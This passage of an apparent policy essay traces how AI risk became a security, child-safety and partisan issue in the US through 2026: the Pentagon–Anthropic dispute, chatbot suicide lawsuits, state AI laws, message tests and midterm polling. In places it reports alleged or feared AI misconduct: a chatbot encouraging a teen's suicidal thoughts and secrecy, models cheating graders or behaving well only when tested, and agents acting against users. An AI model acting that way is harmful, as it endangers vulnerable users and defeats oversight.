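The history Khlaaf and West recount suggests that fear of a rival doesn't by itself lower standards, since the United States set strict nuclear standards at the height of the Cold War. The outcome depends on whether someone outside the race has the power to inspect and refuse. Wasil and colleagues used a national-security argument to ask for inspectors on the nuclear model, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want. They also described a loss-of-control scenario in which competitive pressure causes the disaster. Khlaaf and West are too quick to group such researchers with people who want the military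 to adopt AI faster.

Setting a numerical limit is also harder for an event that has never happened. Nobody has data on AI systems escaping control comparable to the failure rates engineers can measure for pumps. While the evidence is limited, it is reasonable to prepare for plausible emergencies, as governments do for pandemics.

This reply is a better defense of what safety researchers proposed than of what the US government did. In 2026 the president preferred a voluntary accord, and the Pentagon was trying to remove limits that a supplier had placed on its own model.

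### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, which it refused to do on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

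Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

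On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on the designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

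Two weeks before the September ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already preparing to run all its classified AI work on other companies' models. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit again on 13 October. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Lin's ruling also remains in effect, so the legal question is still open.

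The government had a serious argument that armed forces need to know their equipment will work, and that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation that elected leaders have ordered. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another company. It went much further by declaring an American company a security risk for openly keeping two contract terms, and other suppliers may now hesitate to set their own limits.

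The case also complicates Khlaaf and West's argument that technology companies should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because here the company wanted a stricter rule than the government did. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would be closer to the public decision that Starr had in mind.

This is a clear example of security language being redirected away from the restraint that some people hoped it would bring. In 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI could endanger national security, and three years later the government cited national security to exclude his company. The reframing did not help protect Anthropic's limits, but it probably did not cause the dispute either. The Pentagon would have wanted AI without restrictions in any case, and the 2018 law is older than the campaign about AI risk.

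### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, some weeks after it was made, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

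VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

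On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Their joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested one (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial does not settle what happened, because an agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general after asking for a pause in one narrow field. The research and the warnings are well established, but the account of the request relies on press reports that the agency disputes.

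If the reports are right, treating AI as a security issue has led officials to ask companies to stop developing a dangerous ability, which is action against the cause of the risk. Treating climate change as a security issue hardly ever led to that kind of action. Governments that called it a security threat raised runways and bought a few electric vehicles, but they did not ask oil companies to stop drilling. On AI, the NSA also urged organizations to move to the newer encryption, which is a form of adaptation.

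AI safety advocates should be careful about taking credit for this. The NSA has guarded its position in code-breaking for decades, and around 1980 it asked American academics to let it review cryptography papers before publication. It would probably have reacted to a breakthrough in 2026 even if nobody had campaigned about AI risk. Its interest was also narrow. A pause in cryptography research protects secrets and bank transfers but does little to stop a future system from escaping human control, and the NSA might want the research to continue under its supervision.

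VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of it, and it may well have prevented harm, but it also fits Wæver's warning that security language moves decisions out of public view. Outsiders cannot tell which models officials stopped, or whether the officials acted to protect the public or to keep an advantage over China. If the reviews rest on no published rule, a later president could end them without the public noticing.

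## How AI risk became a health and child-safety issue, 2023 to 2026

While the NSA was privately examining models, parents were suing over a different kind of AI harm. In spring 2023 newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a chatbot on the app Character.AI. The judge refused almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

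### The Raine case

The best-known case concerns ChatGPT, which has far more users than Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also said that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a post on how it hoped to improve its safeguards.

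In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

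More families sued, and California's courts put the cases before a single judge in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 cases on 1 December 2026. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a design defect caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those stricter rules don't apply.

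Some of the victims were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes eight of the early cases. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

The American Psychological Association issued an advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025, before the Raine suit. In November it warned in another advisory that chatbots and wellness apps lacked the evidence and regulation needed to make them safe for mental-health care. Like the medical campaign on climate change, these advisories had no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission had more power because it enforces US consumer law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

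State attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states, including Iowa, Kansas and Arizona, filed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports the states' main claim, that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Kris Kobach, the Republican attorney general of Kansas, saying it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills submitted had not received even a committee vote.

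Much of this campaign grew out of an older one against social media. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims repeat those they had recently settled with Meta, including the charge that the company designed its product to keep children hooked. This is frame bridging again, since parents who already distrusted Instagram needed little persuading about chatbots. The campaign also borrowed remedies designed for social media, such as age checks and limits on how long a child can use a service.

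### Testing which harms move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that people worried about human extinction from AI should talk to the public about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public concern about AI, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three organizations have an interest in finding that the right message can mobilize people. But the paper treats extinction as a real danger, so the team had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

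In Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when experts released their one-sentence statement on the subject, but even then they were rare. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of the deaths of the Belgian man, Setzer and Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with the Raine story. California's legislature was also debating AI bills that month, so the story may not explain the whole increase. The data end a few weeks later, too soon to show whether the interest lasted.

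The paper also draws on a survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025, before the Raine suit, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Sixty percent worried about what AI would do to human relationships, and 57 percent worried about jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But the paper also reports that in various polls about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. When pollsters ask, then, people seem to worry about loss of control about as much as they worry about relationships.

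The researchers sorted respondents to the same survey into 20 groups and picked out the two they thought campaigners could mobilize most easily. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and wealthier, feel more secure at work, and worry about society as a whole. Both groups take part in politics more than most people do.

The message test came last, on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to act. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most likely to make them act more often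 than as least likely.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest; strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst; strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst, mostly because of one message |
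| Existential risk | Lowest average score; last or second-last in most groups |

Jobs scored best, but people in focus groups rarely connected their own job worries with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that wants people to contact a legislator may therefore do better by focusing on risks to children.

The result for mental health is a problem for anyone who wants to present AI as a health issue. One message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, pulled down the theme's average. Without it the theme scored about zero, still much worse than the theme of children. Parents' fear for their children seems to move people more than concern about health as such. When a theme has only three one-sentence messages, a single one can change the average a lot, so the extinction messages may have done badly partly because of their wording.

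The test has other limits. It ranked messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would move people. It had no comparison group that read nothing, and participants had to predict their own behaviour, a weakness shared by the five-country climate experiment by Dasandi and colleagues. It took place two months after the Raine suit, when chatbots and children were in the news. The September 2026 Politico poll suggests that most Americans no longer find the idea of AI destroying humanity strange. But the poll did not test whether the belief leads anyone to act, so it doesn't directly contradict Trippenbach and colleagues.

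They offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first fits poorly with their own evidence, because a teenager's suicide also reminds people of death, yet it drew enormous interest. The third is more convincing, because every adult has been a teenager and many have raised one.

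### A victim with a name

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl they have read about, but will hardly notice a tax cut that lets hospitals decline and causes a few more deaths among strangers. Most deaths from climate change are of the second kind. In 2009, EPA could estimate how much a heat wave raises the death rate, but could not identify which of the dead would have lived in a cooler climate. The emissions also came from billions of engines and chimneys over many decades. Raine's parents, by contrast, could name their son and the company they held responsible, and they had the messages as evidence.

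A nearby cause is easier to describe to a jury or a legislator, but identifying one doesn't show how much harm chatbots do overall. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. That implies roughly 800 million users, of whom some 72,000 would die by suicide each year at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it beforehand. Individual cases therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, just as researchers who studied only droughts followed by violence couldn't tell how often droughts occur without it.

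Courts can decide these cases without that answer, because a judge or jury has to determine whether a particular design was defective and contributed to a particular death. The chat logs are better evidence of this than anything a heat wave victim could produce against a power company. There is no comparable victim of loss of control so far, so advocates who worry about it have to rely on forecasts, as the *Lancet* commission did in 2009.

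### Chatbot laws and frontier laws

California passed its first chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. It required operators to tell users they were talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes it in detail. In October, New York banned twelve categories of chatbot features for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

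Both states, along with Illinois, have also passed laws on frontier AI. The two sets of laws have little in common.

| Law | Stated concern | Who must comply | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Harm to children, including severe psychological harm | Operators of companion chatbots, probably including some general-purpose ones | Check ages or protect every user as a child; if children are allowed, assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and follow a crisis protocol | January 2027; most duties July 2027 |
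| New York S9051B | Unsafe chatbot features for minors | Chatbot providers | Verify ages; no chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations with children | January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
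| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to several hundred separate suicides would not meet this definition. The law also mentions models that evade their developer's control, and it requires the largest developers to consider the risks of models they use only inside the company, where loss of control might begin.

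The chatbot laws apply only once a company offers a chatbot to the public, and they mostly govern what it may say to a child. A developer could comply fully and still be training a model that deceives the developer's own engineers. Eichen and Leong point out that Adam's Law largely exempts operators that identify minors and keep them out. These operators only have to meet the age-check rule and publish an account of how they do so, without carrying out the risk assessment or the audit. Like a scrubber on a coal plant, an age check can remove the harm that people complain about without addressing the larger problem. An age check also would not have helped the three adults among the five people whose deaths featured in the early ChatGPT cases.

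So the chatbot laws probably do almost nothing directly about loss of control, though they may have a small indirect effect. A model trained to please its users can learn to agree with their delusions, and researchers worry that a model trained to score well can learn to cheat its graders. Developers who work on the first problem could learn something about the second. But the laws don't require that work, and a company can satisfy much of them with filters and parental alerts.

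### Wider rules or narrow fixes

Trippenbach and colleagues expect public demand to spread from one kind of harm to others. A legislature that wants to prevent chatbot suicides might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that once these measures exist, governments can use them against catastrophic risks too. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating a lasting ability to regulate AI, and that the industry might dismiss the subject as a moral panic.

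Adam's Law partly supports their hope, since it requires risk assessments and audits, but the assessments cover harm to children. An auditor who knows how to check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a crisis line has not learned how to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. The state would still need different experts for that, though hiring them might be easier once companies were used to audits.

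The dates of the frontier laws count against a stronger claim in the paper, that lawmakers will not act against the industry unless the public cares. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, five months before the Raine suit, and passed it in June. California's SB 53 also dates from before the suit. Both bills became law that year, when the public still ranked AI low among its concerns. The Raine case may have made SB 53 easier to pass in September, and both bills easier for the governors to sign, but it did not prompt either bill. These laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report accidents. Public pressure may matter more for stricter rules, such as a power to stop a company from training a model.

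Some advocates fear the opposite, that chatbots will use up the attention legislators have for AI. California and New York show little sign of this. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 within weeks of each other, and New York's governor signed the chatbot law ten months after the RAISE Act. But crowding out would show up, if anywhere, in states where a frontier bill died because legislators felt they had already dealt with AI, not in states that passed both kinds of law.

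The families' lawsuits could have wider effects than the chatbot laws. If the courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, people harmed in other ways, such as by an AI agent that damages their business, could try to rely on the same rule. The prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason to test more carefully. This incentive works less well against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and the worst kind might leave no one able to bring a lawsuit.

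The eight states' October suits are the best evidence so far that the two concerns can be combined. Alongside the claims about children, the states complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa has a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. AI safety researchers have made similar complaints for years, but these appear in lawsuits that most voters will know as cases about children.

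Not all the officials who brought the suits want to slow AI down. JB McCuskey, West Virginia's attorney general, said the lawsuits were not meant to hold back the technology, which he expected to cure cancer, help the military and be better than China's. His condition was that "it can't hurt our children". A company could meet that condition by making its chatbot safer for teenagers, and still build more powerful models as fast as before.

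## AI in party politics, 2019 to 2026, and whether climate is the right comparison

In 2020 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a research agenda on keeping AI from causing human extinction. They warned that beliefs about AI safety could divide along party lines, as beliefs about climate change had. There was little sign of this at the time. AI was so new to politics that most American politicians had no party position to follow, and several states passed AI laws with votes from both parties.

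### How an issue becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why the parties agreed on AI at first and why that agreement began to weaken. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also used votes, speeches and testimony to follow AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

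In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Sixty-five percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate: 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something looser. With only about 43 Democrats in the survey, a party gap would have to reach roughly 17 points to be statistically significant, so the disagreement is better established than the agreement.

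The paper names four things that can divide the parties: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue falls into. Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial software, which estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, shows why the definition matters. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, which drew opposition over whether racial bias was a real problem. Its Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, so that the public could see how the software weighed each factor. The amended bill passed unanimously.

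In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. In 2019, both parties voted to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A 2021 bill required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against it, even though it contained no penalties.

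Two Colorado bills show how the groups involved affect whether a vote splits along party lines. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the state paused purchases of facial-recognition systems by police and schools. The pause was stricter, but it won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill. Six academics testified for it, and the only opposing witnesses came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology.

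Businesses sometimes support regulation. The American Bail Coalition, whose members lose customers when judges release defendants without bail, helped draft the Idaho bill.

Four cases can't separate these influences, because the two Colorado bills differed in subject, tools and witnesses. Jacobson and her co-authors studied only bills that became law, so they could not see how often party conflict kills a bill. Their account is still useful for AI, particularly the suggestion that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which a Republican may accept a notice requirement to head off something stronger while a Democrat accepts it as a first step. The state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and both parties have tended to accept light rules of this sort. Support for these laws is therefore poor evidence that Republicans would vote to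 let the government stop a company from training a model.

### Choosing the policy area

Political scientists use "subsystem" for a policy area, such as insurance or education, that has its own committees, agencies, lobbyists and habitual arguments. A new issue like AI could belong to several subsystems. Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" for steering an issue towards the one where it will meet the least conflict. In Colorado, including schools in the facial-recognition bill kept it from being just another argument about the police. Climate advocates did something similar when they put their clauses into the annual defence law, which goes through the armed services committees rather than those that handle energy.

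The survey suggests that presenting AI as a security issue is riskier than it looks. Sixty-five percent of Democratic legislators thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 percent. An advocate who presents AI as a military question is likely to restart an existing argument about military power. Emphasising protection against foreign hackers or home-made pathogens is probably safer, since both parties oppose these threats.

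Child safety looks like an even better frame. Among the legislators, 53 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans considered personalized recommendations, such as those on social media, more risky than beneficial. By contrast, the legal version of the climate health frame depended on the EPA, whose powers the parties had been fighting over for decades.

But each policy area has its own remedies. Legislators who work on child safety know about age checks, and those who work on defence know about weapons purchases and bases. The area with the least conflict may also have the least power over how companies train their models. Loss of control belongs to no established area, so advocates can choose which one to present it under, but no committee already regards it as its job.

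### The party gap in 2026

By 2026 the parties' supporters differed on AI, though much less than on climate change. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

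The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys of about 1,300 people each. In June and July, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is less than half the gap on whether the federal government should do more about climate change.

The surveys also asked how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years. The party gap varied a good deal by subject.

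| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| US competition with China (February–March) | 47% | 40% | 7 points |
| Mental health (February–March) | 52% | 46% | 6 points |

The partisan gaps are smallest on the subjects closest to the security and health frames, and largest on the environment. With samples of this size, gaps of six or seven points could be due to chance. The small gaps are encouraging for people who use either frame, but the answer on China is hard to interpret. Someone who fears that AI will help China overtake the United States would give the same answer as someone who fears that it will make the rivalry more dangerous, but the two would want opposite policies. In the September survey,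 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want the government to prioritize competing with countries like China.

The gap widens when a question names politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans in the February–March survey said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. In the same survey, the parties were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. The 65-point gap on Harris and Trump was the smallest for any issue tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because people judge politicians by party on almost everything, but it indicates how far opinion could move if AI became firmly attached to one side.

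Party views of AI already show signs of shifting. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, and that Democrats have since become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government can regulate AI effectively, presumably because of who is now in power. In a 2019 survey that Jacobson and her co-authors cite, Democrats had been more supportive than Republicans of developing AI, so the technology itself did not determine which party would be wary of it.

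### Splits inside the parties

Many Republican voters disagree with President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, resisted Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and that the White House told Utah Republicans it opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters mostly did not accept that no regulation was best.

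Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, surveyed about 750 Republican voters in May and found that 85 percent supported independent audits of advanced AI companies (ARI 2026). The group told respondents that the audits would check for "major national security risks", which probably raised support. Another question offered two kinds of government safety review or "neither", so respondents who wanted light regulation had no good answer.

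Other polls with less leading questions had similar results. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in April preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Voters were split on a similar choice in Politico's September poll, so the wording matters.

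*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the September survey trusted their own party more than the other on AI. Roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. These voters have no clear party cue to follow on AI, and either party could still provide one.

### Money and votes in the midterms

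Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, competed over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Each network had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

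*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money did not follow party lines. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's network supported the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's network spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent.

The largest contest was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's side defeated Bores but not his position.

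After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centres spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

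*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, so the count mostly reflects how their spending fared.

Data centres, which house the computers AI companies need to train and run their models, mattered more to voters than either network did. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, well above the AI super PACs' total, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

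Newsweek also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had records favourable to the AI industry. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Republicans were also losing because of other issues, including the cost of living and the president's unpopularity. A Democratic consultant told the magazine that the election was "about costs and corruption". The complaints about data centres concerned electricity bills, water and tax breaks, and hardly any of this was about AI systems escaping control.

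The campaign could still affect that danger, because developers need enormous computing power to train frontier models. If one county rejects a data centre, the developer may simply build it in the next, but many rejections would slow construction. Before the election, congressional Republicans proposed a narrower remedy, a bill to stop consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require. If it had passed, it would have addressed the complaint about electricity bills and let construction continue.

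Data centres are also the issue most likely to make AI partisan. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In August Trump wrote that a community would refuse data centres only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

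Republican voters had not followed their leaders by the summer. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. Dunlap thought that politicians divided over climate change first and voters followed. Politicians have divided here too, but voters in both parties moved the same way in those four months. The second survey ended in July, before the heaviest campaigning, so it can't show whether the Democrats' advertising later made Republicans less opposed.

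### Whether to accept partisan allies

AI safety advocates disagree about what to do with this popularity. Some want to avoid partisan groups, because Republicans may turn against a cause they hear about mainly from Democrats. Funders also worry that supporting a group on one side will make the other side unwilling to work with them.

Garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a popular issue stays popular when partisans support it, and that a politician who adopts a popular position looks better without making the position look worse. Garrison's examples include Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis, both unpopular policies that had drawn fierce partisan criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they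 disliked him but agreed with him.

Garrison also argues that Trump, who will probably be president for two more years, may be the only person who could order a pause in frontier development. He thinks Trump will act only if the issue becomes much more prominent, and adds that partisan speakers have many of the largest audiences.

These examples show that a president may give way when a policy is unpopular. They don't show that his supporters will keep their beliefs when the other party takes up the cause, and people who want to avoid partisan allies fear that they won't. The climate evidence supports caution here. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, a climate message from Democratic leaders made Republicans more likely to call climate change a hoax. But the experiment took place in 2018, long after the parties had divided on climate, and a party cue may have less effect on people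 who already have their own reason to agree, such as Republicans who object to a data centre near their homes.

The disagreement depends partly on what advocates want. A presidential order requires political pressure on only one person, and partisan attacks may provide it. A law is more likely to survive the next election if both parties vote for it. Garrison also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, so in practice the proposal is to recruit partisans on both sides. That would avoid much of the danger if advocates can find enough willing Republicans with an audience.

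If a new survey finds that the share of Republicans who want more regulation has fallen well below 58 percent since Democrats won an election partly on the issue of data centres, that would support the cautious side.

### Where the climate comparison holds

The best-known comparisons of AI and climate change concern urgency and institutions more than party politics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Reuters in May 2023 that AI might be the more urgent threat. He added that the remedy for climate change is clear, which is to stop burning carbon, but that nobody knows what to do about AI. Later that year, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Their proposal assumes that the two problems are similar, while Hinton stressed a difference, and both comparisons are reasonable because the problems are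 only partly alike.

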